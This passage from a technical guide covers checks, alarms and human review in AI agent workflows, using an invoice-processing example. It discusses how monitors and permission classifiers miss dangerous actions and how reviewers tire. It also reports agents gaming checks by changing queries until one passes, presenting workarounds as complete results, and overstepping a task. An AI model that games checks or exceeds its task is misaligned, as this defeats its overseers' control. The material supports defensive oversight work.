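The main objection to provenance links is that they can make unsupported claims more convincing. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 4,927 people in the United States read AI-written answers to questions on topics such as inflation and vaccines. Links raised participants' trust in the answers, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones.

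Leaving out the links would remove this unearned trust, but it would also remove the quickest way to check a claim. In the experiment, participants who saw links clicked more and spent more time evaluating the answers, but they didn't trust the bad links any less. A workflow therefore can't rely on readers to do the checking, and the harness has to test each link before anyone sees it.

It can also show the reader the passage itself. If the supplier report printed Keller's sentence below the claim, the purchasing staff could see the words "second half" and "lamp orders" without opening the 60-page document. Li and Aral didn't test this design, so we don't know how many readers would notice the mismatch.

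## What should happen when a check fails

When a citation check finds that the cited page doesn't support a sentence, the harness can delete the sentence, mark it for the reader or ask the agent for a better source. Every check needs a response because detection alone can't prevent harm, a point made in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world.

### Six responses

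Suppose the ledger's API again ignores the supplier and reports 212 unpaid invoices for Keller instead of 7, and the count identity exposes the error. The harness can respond in several ways.

| Response | What the harness does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the failure and passes on 212 | Nobody may read the log |
| Warn the agent | Passes on 212 with a note that it failed a test | The agent may use the number anyway |
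| Withhold the value | Removes 212 and gives the agent the reason | After a false alarm, the agent loses a correct value |
| Retry | Sends the same query again | A lasting fault gives the same wrong number |
| Stop the run | Ends the agent's work | Some tasks remain half done |
| Hand over | Sends the case to a clerk | It takes up a person's time |

For an action such as a payment, the equivalent of withholding is blocking.

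Retrying helps only if the fault is temporary. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent every call twice and used the second result. This raised the share of completed ToolMaze workflows from 39.9% to 60.4% when a fault affected only the first call to a tool, but only from 25.6% to 27.0% when it affected every call. The harness also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run.

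Stopping is safer, but *Physical AI* warns that a safe stop doesn't ensure that the task recovers. If the harness stops the agent partway through the month's invoices, some may be in the ledger but unpaid. It is usually better to set aside the one suspicious invoice and let the agent continue with the rest. Stopping everything makes sense when the fault, such as an ignored filter, probably affects every item.

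A harness can also combine responses. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests rule-based checks on tool calls. Its harness returns a faulty call with feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter, so the agent can revise it. If the agent reaches the retry limit, the harness blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history, including all the feedback. Without the limit, an agent that never finds an acceptable call could keep trying forever.

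### When the check itself breaks

A check can crash, time out or lose its connection to the database. It fails open if the work then continues unchecked, and fails closed if the work stops.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, can attach programs called hooks that run before a tool call and can block it. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, most hooks that crash, time out or can't start because of a mistyped path fail open by default, meaning that the call goes through. A hook that ends with exit code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, doesn't normally block the call either. Claude Code shows an error notice, but it may go unread if the agent is working unattended. Setting `onFailure` to "block" makes the hook fail closed. To test this setting, a user can point the hook at a missing script, ask for a harmless command and confirm that Claude Code blocks it.

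Failing closed can do more damage than the error it guards against. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a global outage in November 2025 after an update to its bot detection system. If the system now receives data it can't read, it uses the last configuration that worked. If that is unavailable, it lets traffic through unchecked, because this is better than taking websites offline. Google also planned, after an outage, to keep serving API requests when a check in its Service Control system fails (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*). *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot control system that fails closed, but acknowledges that this may cause failures in time-critical work.

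If a check can't run, the workflow should block the item (fail closed) when an unchecked item would do more harm than a delay, and otherwise let it through (fail open). A payment can usually wait an hour, so its check should fail closed. A formatting check on an internal report can fail open. A check can also use the last good data if that data changes slowly. Yesterday's list of approved suppliers is good enough for most invoices, but a check for duplicate payments that relies on yesterday's data could miss an invoice already paid this morning.

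A broken check should never count as a pass. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by agents, the test program records a failure when a database check takes more than 30 seconds. It also won't run an agent with an empty list of tools, because that agent couldn't do anything and its run would look like one in which the agent had chosen not to act.

### Warning, permission and withholding

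Dip and colleagues compared several responses to the same failed check. They asked seven open-weight models how many of a catalog's 400 records met two or three conditions. The catalog's API had one of six hidden faults, such as ignoring the last condition, and returned a plausible count with a success code. The fault affected every call, so repeating the query gave the same number.

| Response to the failed check | Wrong | Lowest and highest model | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct when there was no fault |
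|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 19–87% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 0–59% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withholding the value | 1.7% | 0–4% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The researchers attribute the improvement to three ingredients: evidence, permission to abstain and enforcement.

Evidence is a test result showing that the response can't be right. Here the evidence came from the harness's extra queries. To measure its effect, the researchers had an LLM judge assess each count with and without those query results. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

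| What the judge received | Verdict passed on as advice | Harness blocked suspect counts |
|---|---|---|
| The response alone | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The response and the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Without evidence, blocking achieved almost nothing because the judge couldn't tell a plausible wrong count from a correct one. Letting agents abstain didn't help without evidence either. A prompt that told them to distrust tools and allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined left 73.3% of answers wrong.

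Permission to abstain matters because agents tend to give a number even when they doubt it. After a warning, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Instructions can define acceptable abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) requires an agent whose sources conflict to report the conflict and refrain from the disputed action. Silently choosing one source doesn't count as abstaining, nor does working around a failed tool and presenting the result as complete.

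Enforcement means that the harness makes the decision.

1. If a count fails the test, the harness sends the query again and repeats the test.
2. If the count fails again, the harness removes it and tells the agent to try a different query or answer that the count can't be determined.
3. If the agent still reports a count that hasn't passed, the harness rejects the answer up to twice.
4. After that, the harness itself answers that the count can't be determined.

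When a count fails a check, it is important to remove it from the output. When the harness rejected unchecked answers but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. For about half of these wrong answers, the agent had kept changing its query until one passed the test, then reported the count from that query.

The 1.7% reflects all three ingredients, since the message in step 2 also permits abstaining. It is also partly a result of the design, because a wrong count can become the final answer only if the test misses it. This is why the result depends so little on the model. Withholding therefore stops only the errors that the test catches, and the same harness let many more errors through when the researchers added faults it wasn't designed for.

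### Three newer models

The researchers also tested three GPT-5.6 models. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the API had a fault.

| Model | No check | Warning | Warning and permission | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol usually acted on a warning, but the other two models often didn't, so a newer model doesn't remove the need for enforcement. On tasks with no fault, the three models' average accuracy was also lower with the warning set-up (71.8%) than with no check (92.1%) or with withholding (98.1%). The reason for the drop is unclear because the researchers can't release the logs of these runs.

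Asking the models to run the consistency test themselves made them too cautious. They gave wrong answers in 4.5% of runs with a fault, but answered only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly. The harness can run the same test without this loss of accuracy on fault-free tasks.

### What withholding costs

Withholding prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. The researchers used the open models' results to estimate what would happen if a quarter of tasks had a fault. Without a check, the agents would answer 90 of every 100 tasks, about 68 correctly and 22 incorrectly. With withholding, they would answer 67, about 65 correctly and 2 incorrectly. The share of answers that were wrong would fall from 24.6% to 3.3%, and the user would lose about 3 right answers per 100 tasks.

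Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. Withholding pays if that ratio is higher than:

break-even ratio = right answers lost / wrong answers avoided

For the runs with a faulty API, the ratio is (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7), or about 0.2, so withholding is worthwhile even if a wrong count does only a fifth as much harm as a right count does good. But when the task was to list the matching records and the API had faults the researchers hadn't designed for, withholding reduced correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1% and wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%. The ratio there is about 1.9, so withholding is worthwhile only if a wrong list does almost twice as much harm as a correct list does good.

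The harness could instead try to repair the count by calculating it another way. On the six original faults, this gave 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones. But on six new faults, 102 of 216 results were wrong, and the harness marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. That label makes an error harder to notice, so automatic repair is suitable only for faults that the harness can positively identify.

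### Notices that help agents finish

Warnings worked much better in the experiments by Panthi and Abdelfattah. When their detector flagged a tool result, the harness kept the result and added a notice that named the broken property and listed tools that might supply the right data. In one case, a weather tool returned text instead of a temperature, and the notice listed the same tool and another weather service. The agent was free to ignore the notice.

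Four models each attempted 80 ToolMaze workflows with hidden faults. With the notices, they completed 90 of 320 runs (28.1%), up from 35 (10.9%) without them. After a notice, agents switched to a listed alternative 48.6% of the time, called some other tool 33.5% of the time and retried the same tool 14.0% of the time.

The list of tools seems to account for most of the benefit. In a separate test with two models and 57 workflows, the agents completed 29 of 114 runs without notices, 30 with a general warning that listed no tools, and 43 when the warning included the list. Adding the list raised the completion rate by 11.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 20.2). This test attached a warning to every tool result, so it measured the effect of the wording, not of the detector. Naming the broken property worked no better than a general caution, but the test could have missed a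 difference smaller than about 18 points.

In a set of retail tasks, notices helped only when the fault would have stopped the agent from finishing. An invalid order status blocked most runs, and notices raised completions from 6 to 20 out of 50. When the payment total didn't match the items, the agent completed 35 of 50 tasks both with and without notices, but nine tasks succeeded only with notices and another nine only without them. Notices can therefore do harm even though they don't block anything.

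### Why both results can be true

The two experiments used different faults. In the count experiment, the wrong number looked normal, and every API call had the same fault. A warned agent could rarely get the right number, so it usually had to choose between giving a suspect answer and giving none. In many ToolMaze workflows, however, another tool could supply the missing data.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. ToolMaze measured completion, which doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an honest report of failure, and 230 of its 320 runs with notices still failed. Dip and colleagues counted wrong answers, so their main result improved when an agent abstained. An agent that abstained on a ToolMaze task that had a solution would not have completed it.

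Their own tests also suggest that agents make fewer errors when an alternative is available. When the warning about a failed count named other tools to try, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%. On nine real APIs, the harness rejected misnamed filters and returned a list of valid parameters. For five, the list included the correct filter, and agents answered correctly in 80% to 100% of runs. For the other four, the filter had to go inside a search string that the faulty documentation didn't mention, and agents answered correctly in 26% to 63% of runs.

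The harness can therefore block an error and still help the agent recover. For Keller's invoices, it could replace the figure of 212 with "The supplier filter had no effect. Use the export tool to list invoices by supplier." If no other tool exists, the harness should instruct the agent to report that it couldn't determine the number.

### When a check should block

Dip and colleagues let only exact checks block a value, because withholding a correct value also does harm. Blocking a correct invoice may lead to a late fee, and an agent that loses good data may be unable to finish its task.

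The comparison depends on the check's precision. Let E be the harm from an error that gets through, and C the harm from blocking a correct item. If the alternative is to let the item through, blocking pays when:

precision × E > (1 − precision) × C

For the detector that raises 16 correct and 14 false alarms per 1,000 invoice records, blocking is worthwhile if E is more than 14/16, or about 0.9, times C. For the version that uses only schemas, which raises 11 correct and 176 false alarms, E has to be more than 16 times C. If a check never raises a false alarm, blocking is always worthwhile. A warning that the agent reliably acts on would weaken the case for blocking, because it would prevent some errors without removing any data.

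The rule is therefore a useful default, but a learned check can reasonably block when it has high precision and errors would be serious. Experimental evidence for the rule is also limited. On 80 ToolMaze workflows, agents completed 32.1% of runs when learned checks withheld data and 33.5% when they only warned. None of those checks had enough examples to meet the harness's threshold for blocking, so the tests don't show how well blocking would work with a reliable learned check.

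An exact check is also not always safe to enforce, because the count identity can fail when the agent's own count is right. Most of the correct answers lost in the main experiment probably involved an API that ignored the word "not", which answered the agent's query correctly but the harness's test queries incorrectly. A precise rule can also be the wrong rule, as the baggage gate was in the airline tests.

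Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in which a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks dangerous actions that the user hasn't authorised. For example, it would stop an agent from deleting branches on a shared server after a vague request to "clean up old branches". The check blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions.

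When a check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. If each block ended the run, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be a problem. In a run with 200 harmless calls, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%, if the alarms were independent. After three consecutive blocks or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is available.

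When the same system flags work returned by a subagent, an agent that the main agent has given part of the task, it only adds a warning. Blocking a deletion leaves the files in place for another attempt, while discarding a subagent's results could waste a lot of correct work.

An accounts department could make the same distinction. If Keller has never billed more than 5,000 euros and sends an invoice for 6,200, the harness can hold the payment until a clerk confirms the amount. It should still keep the invoice in the ledger, because removing it would make the month's totals wrong if the invoice is correct.

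## False alarms and the people who receive them

The clerk who has to confirm Keller's 6,200-euro invoice may have dozens of other alarms to check. If most of them are false, the clerk may start dismissing them unread, and an error can go through even though a check has flagged it.

### Rare errors and low precision

Suppose a check on the month's 1,000 invoice entries catches 90% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 18 of the 20 wrong entries and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, point to a real error. With p for the error rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

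precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the check flags only about 5 correct entries, and its precision is 79%. Better detection helps much less. A check that caught all 20 errors but still flagged 5% of correct entries would have a precision of 29%, because the clerk would still get the 49 false alarms.

The same check also becomes less precise as the agent improves.

| Wrong entries per 1,000 | Errors flagged | Precision at 5% false alarms | Precision at 0.5% false alarms |
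|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 27% | 79% |
| 10 | 9 | 15% | 65% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 8% | 47% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3% | 27% |

When errors fall from 20 to 2, alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate fall only from 67 to about 52. If the clerk spends three minutes on each alarm, finding one real error takes 11 minutes with the old agent and 86 minutes with the new one. A check keeps its precision only if its false-alarm rate falls about as fast as the error rate, so a team that switches to a better model should readjust its checks.

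If the clerk corrects only a share h of the flagged errors, the residual silent rate rises from p(1 − d) to p(1 − dh). *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, sets this share at 80%. An 80% share would leave 5.6 invoice errors a month instead of 2, and a 50% share would leave 11.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals and security centres

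A nurses' association quoted in *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* defines alarm fatigue as sensory overload. Too many alarms make clinicians less sensitive to the sound and more likely to miss an important one. Computer security has the same problem, called "alert fatigue".

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund et al., 2026), a review of 13 studies, cites an average of 150 to 400 alarms a day, most of them false, and a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Clinicians override 79.8% of hospital software warnings that two drugs may interact, according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue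 Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban et al., 2026) cites one large security centre where about one alert in 10,000 belonged to a real attack.

These figures show how often people dismiss alarms, and dismissing a false alarm is the right response. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, and only five of their 44 studies examined what happened to patients. The evidence that security analysts make worse decisions under a stream of false alerts comes largely from the analysts' own accounts.

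Someone who ignores alarms may also be making a reasonable choice. A clerk who knows that 3% of alarms are real has little reason to spend long on each. An error missed for this reason does the same damage as one missed through tiredness, but the remedy is more precise alarms rather than a break.

### Approving an agent's commands

The closest measurements for AI agents come from permission requests. Claude Code can ask its user for approval before running a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

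To find out how carefully people check requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers. Each tester's session included one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier let 116 through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those, so adding human approval to the classifier would have raised detection by about half a percentage point.

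Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses.

Anthropic produced these figures and published them to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful. The comparison leaves out how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed many more dangerous actions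 than Anthropic had reported.

A permission request appears for every action of a given type, whether or not anything looks wrong, while an error alarm comes with a reason for suspicion. People may therefore look at alarms more closely.

They may also be more careful when bad requests are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. The two experiments differ in many ways, but 7 bad requests in 18 is a far higher share than Anthropic's testers faced, and participants had little time to get tired over 18 requests.

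People who are careful in one kind of review may be less careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

Code reviewers also become more lenient with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. The agents may have improved during those months, which would justify some of the change.

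### More review, less safety

If reviewers get worse as their workload grows, sending them more cases can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation of 125 agent actions. A program gives each action a risk score, and a reviewer receives the actions that score above a threshold. In one version, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 cases. Each further case lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

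A high threshold makes the program let too many dangerous actions through, but a low one sends the reviewer so many cases that they tire and let too many through themselves. In this version, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received 64% of all actions, compared with 57% when the reviewer received everything. For a reviewer who stays reliable for 50 cases, the best share to send was 72%.

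The result comes from a model, not a human study, and it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Nobody has fitted the 2-point decline to data from real people. About two thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, so the 64% is not a guide to how many actions an ordinary workflow should refer to a person. In the model, a fresh reviewer also makes no mistakes, unlike Anthropic's testers.

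In this model, a weaker check can lead to more corrections. Suppose the clerk tires in the same way and goes through the 67 invoice alarms in one sitting, in random order. The average chance of recognising a real error is then 73%, so the clerk finds about 13 of the 18. A check that detects only 80% of errors but has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% raises about 21 alarms. The clerk is still fresh after reviewing them all and finds all 16 real errors.

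### False alarms from language models

Teams often assign reviewing to a second language model, which doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test, the classifier's detection rate stayed the same regardless of session length. But a model can raise many false alarms, and the number can depend on how someone presents the work.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge whether restaurant recommendations met a customer's criteria, such as price and good service. Half of the recommendations failed one criterion, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. When the models saw only the recommendation and the evidence, they rejected 39% of the correct recommendations. When they also saw a detailed account of the steps the recommending assistant had supposedly taken, they rejected 60%. They caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations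 in both cases. At these rates, the 980 correct invoice entries would cause 382 false alarms without the account and 588 with it.

Individual models differed widely from the average. Qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 98%, while the rates of two Claude Opus models changed little. Qwen was also about as confident when it rejected correct work as when it accepted it, so ignoring low-confidence alarms wouldn't have helped.

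Much of the problem came from unlabeled evidence. In about 60% of the false alarms, the model's explanation was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this explanation. With the most elaborate account, it also cut false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three models most prone to them. Even with the names added, those models rejected more correct work as the account got longer.

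A harness should therefore label each piece of evidence and leave out the agent's description of how carefully it worked. Such descriptions can also lead a reviewer to miss real errors. In Heumann's decompilation project, the reviewing agent accepted wrong code because of comments justifying it. The restaurant experiment doesn't cover errors that the evidence doesn't reveal, and a detailed account might help a reviewer find some of those.

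### Alarm budgets

An alarm budget starts from the number of alarms people can handle. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) formulates this as an optimisation problem in which the best threshold catches the most errors while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below a limit α. If the clerk has time for 10 false alarms a month among 980 correct entries, α is about 1%.

The limit on the false-alarm rate has to account for the number of items checked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a 1% rate means one false alarm in 100 harmless actions, but 10,000 in a million.

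Keeping alarms within a limit usually means missing more errors. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, a fast filter, flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions, which reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. The table applies these rates to the month's invoices.

| Set-up | Errors flagged, of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
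|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 18.7 | 83 | 18% |
| Both stages | 16.6 | 4 | 81% |

The second stage saves the clerk 79 false alarms but misses about two more errors. That is a good trade if the clerk would otherwise dismiss most alarms. For errors that could do serious damage, it might be better to pay for more reviewers.

A check can meet its overall limit on false alarms and still have a high false alarm rate for one group. Suppose 50 of the month's correct entries come from new suppliers, and all 10 false alarms are on those entries. The overall rate is 1%, but the rate for new suppliers is 20%, and the clerk will soon learn to ignore alarms about them.

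The workflow also needs a rule for months when the alarms exceed the budget. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, above that load, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. For invoices, payments should wait until the clerk has dealt with their alarms, because releasing them with the alarms unread would make the detected errors silent again.

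The same framework recommends putting known errors into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This gives an estimate of h, the share of flagged errors that the clerk corrects. The harness must track the planted errors so that none leads to a payment if the clerk approves it.

### Grouping and ranking

One fault can set off many alarms. If Keller changes the layout of its invoices and the reading program starts confusing two fields, the clerk may get 31 alarms with the same cause. The harness can combine them into one message that names the supplier and the field. However, grouping can hide an unrelated error. If the clerk looks at three of the 31, finds them harmless and dismisses the rest, he or she will miss a swapped digit in one of the others. It is safer to group alarms only when the invoices failed the same check in the same way, and to rerun the check on each invoice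 after fixing the cause.

Ranking puts the most suspicious alarms first, so a reviewer who runs out of time has at least seen those. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this on eight sets of security alerts. In one company, six detection rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week. Their program gave an alert a higher score if the same computer had many alerts close together, if those alerts were of different kinds, or if the alert's kind was rare. The score also depended on the alert's severity and whether it recurred at regular intervals.

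The combined score reached an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. Most of the data came from test networks with simulated attacks, and the study didn't measure whether analysts became less tired or caught more attacks.

The method may work less well for an agent's mistakes. An attacker who moves through a network tends to set off several alarms, while a single misread amount may set off only one. A score that ranks clusters of alarms higher would put that error near the bottom of the list. For invoices, ranking alarms by the money at stake and each check's past precision makes more sense.

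### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Anthropic's data suggest that people take a whole plan more seriously than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, but it does show that they don't approve plans automatically.

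A long record of finished steps seems to be a poor way to make errors visible. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when the display listed each of the agent's steps with summaries in between.

Reviewing a plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task, for example if it intends to pay invoices that the finance manager wanted to dispute. But a review can't catch the agent later misreading 1,480 as 1,840, so code still has to check each payment and make sure it stays within the approved plan.

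Fewer decisions don't necessarily make people more careful. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether to allow each kind, forbid it or have the assistant ask. The average number of requests fell from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than the group that was asked about every action.

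Participants in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan added some participants to the rules group later without random assignment, which could explain part of the difference.

### Severity levels and better messages

People can use severity levels to see which alarms need attention first. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how one hospital's three levels worked.

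| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels covered different kinds of error, so the table doesn't prove that the label itself changed what people did. But reminders made up 42% of all alerts and almost never stopped a prescription. An accounts department could put alarms like these in a monthly report instead of interrupting anyone. It could hold a payment that might be a duplicate and put an unusual due date on the clerk's morning list.

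The message also has to show what is at stake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, 105 of which involved human approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should also show whether the user could undo the action. For Keller's invoice, "Ledger 1,840 euros, purchase order 1,480 euros, payment due today" gives the clerk the mismatch and the deadline, which "Anomaly detected" leaves out.

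### Retiring imprecise checks

Removing checks that mostly raise unhelpful alerts can make people more receptive to the rest. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose alert system produced an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, alerts fell by 75% and clinicians accepted the system more readily. However, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, a review of measures against alarm overload, found little direct evidence that managing alarms better improves patient safety.

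Some imprecise checks only need to be repaired. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells doctors to verify a patient's list of medicines. The alert goes off if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacists have finished their part, so changing when it runs could remove many false alarms.

For a check that nobody can repair, the cost of finding one real error is:

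cost per real error = time per alarm / precision

At the airline baggage gate's precision of 5%, a person who spent three minutes on each alarm would need an hour to find one real error. Such a check is worth keeping only if missing the error would do more harm than losing that hour, and no quicker check would catch it. Even this calculation overstates the check's value, because it leaves out the attention that false alarms take away from other alarms.

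The precision in this formula shouldn't come only from the clerk's daily decisions. If the clerk dismisses a real alarm without reading it, the records will show a false alarm, and the department may retire a check that works. Somebody with enough time should first investigate a random sample of the dismissed alarms.

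## Placing several checks in one workflow and adding up their cost

Besides taking a clerk's time, a check adds calls and delay to every run, takes effort to build, and sometimes rejects correct work.

### What a check costs

Calls and delay are the easiest overheads to measure. In the counting tasks with a faulty API, Dip and colleagues found that runs took an average of 9.2 seconds with no check, 18.9 seconds when the harness sent extra queries and withheld failed counts, and 47.2 seconds when an LLM judge assessed the results of such queries. The harness made no extra model calls, but its runs used more tokens than those with the judge (9,055 against 6,287) because the agent took more turns. These figures come from runs with a fault. Most runs in ordinary use have none, so the overhead of checking a correct result matters more.

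The amount of engineering work depends on the task. *VReAct (2026)*, a design for verification in agents, aims for a basic set of checks that takes a few hundred lines of code and no model calls. A model can write many of the rules. Zhang and colleagues had one produce 16 airline rules from the policy document in a single call, and the rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 test cases. But people had to write those cases and audit the reference rules behind them. For *PolicyGuard*, researchers checked 48 machine-written checklist items by hand against a 167-line policy. One item required customers to supply their own reservation number, although the policy lets the agent look it up.

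A rule can block correct work. Yu and colleagues replayed their airline rules over recorded runs and found that one, which requires the customer's confirmation, would have blocked 5 of the 6 bookings in successful runs. Their program flags a rule only when this share exceeds 90%, so it did not flag this one. Some of the five refusals may have been right, since a successful run can still break the policy.

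Changing the model can also change how gates affect task success. Reddy and colleagues chose their gates using a smaller model. With gpt-5.2, those gates raised overall success but lowered it on three tasks where they rejected calls. A team that switches models therefore has to audit its gates again.

### Measured rates and running costs

The table gives the best figures from the studies of each practice. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

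| Practice and test | Errors caught | Correct items flagged | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before an action: shell commands (Althoubi) | 95.8% | 10.0% | Local lookups |
| Learned assertions on tool results (Panthi and Abdelfattah) | 79.6% | 1.39% | No extra model call |
| Reconciliation: count identity (Dip and colleagues) | 97.2% | 0% | 5.2 extra queries per correct count |
| Executable tests written by a model (Konstantinou and colleagues) | 25% | – | One extra conversation per program |
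| Read-back before a retry (Mansoor and colleagues) | 76% fewer runs with duplicates | – | About 1% more tokens in Li's test |
| Cross-check: reviews by two models (Song) | 56.7% | – | Two model reviews |
| Citation check (DeepFact with GPT-5) | About 80% | About 8% | $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1 |
| LLM judge that sees extra query results (Dip and colleagues) | 82.4% | 13.9% | 2 extra model calls per run |
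| Person approving commands (Anthropic) | 13.6% | – | The user's time for every request |

These figures don't rank the practices, because each test used different faults. The count identity and the learned assertions both did much worse on faults they weren't designed for, and Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to expose.

The models and units differ too. One rate is per shell command, another is per run, and a third is per claim in a report. The costs are in queries, tokens, dollars and people's time. A team can compare the checks fairly by planting the same errors in its own data and running every check on that data.

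### How often to check a long run

Some checks cover many steps at once. Suppose an agent moves the supplier records to a new database in a long series of steps, each building on the ones before. Comparing the old and new databases takes as much work as C steps, errors arise at rate r per step, and the harness makes the comparison every k steps.

Spread over the interval, the check costs C/k per step. An error occurs on average halfway between two checks, so the agent has to redo about k/2 steps for each one. If errors are rare enough that an interval seldom contains two, this gives:

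cost per step = C/k + rk/2

Longer intervals lower the first term and raise the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −C/k² + r/2, is zero:

k = √(2C/r)

If a check takes as much work as 2 steps and one step in 100 goes wrong, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 2 / 0.01) = 20 steps. For every step of the task, checks then add 0.1 steps of work and repeated work adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Checking every 10 or every 40 steps raises that total to 0.25, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough.

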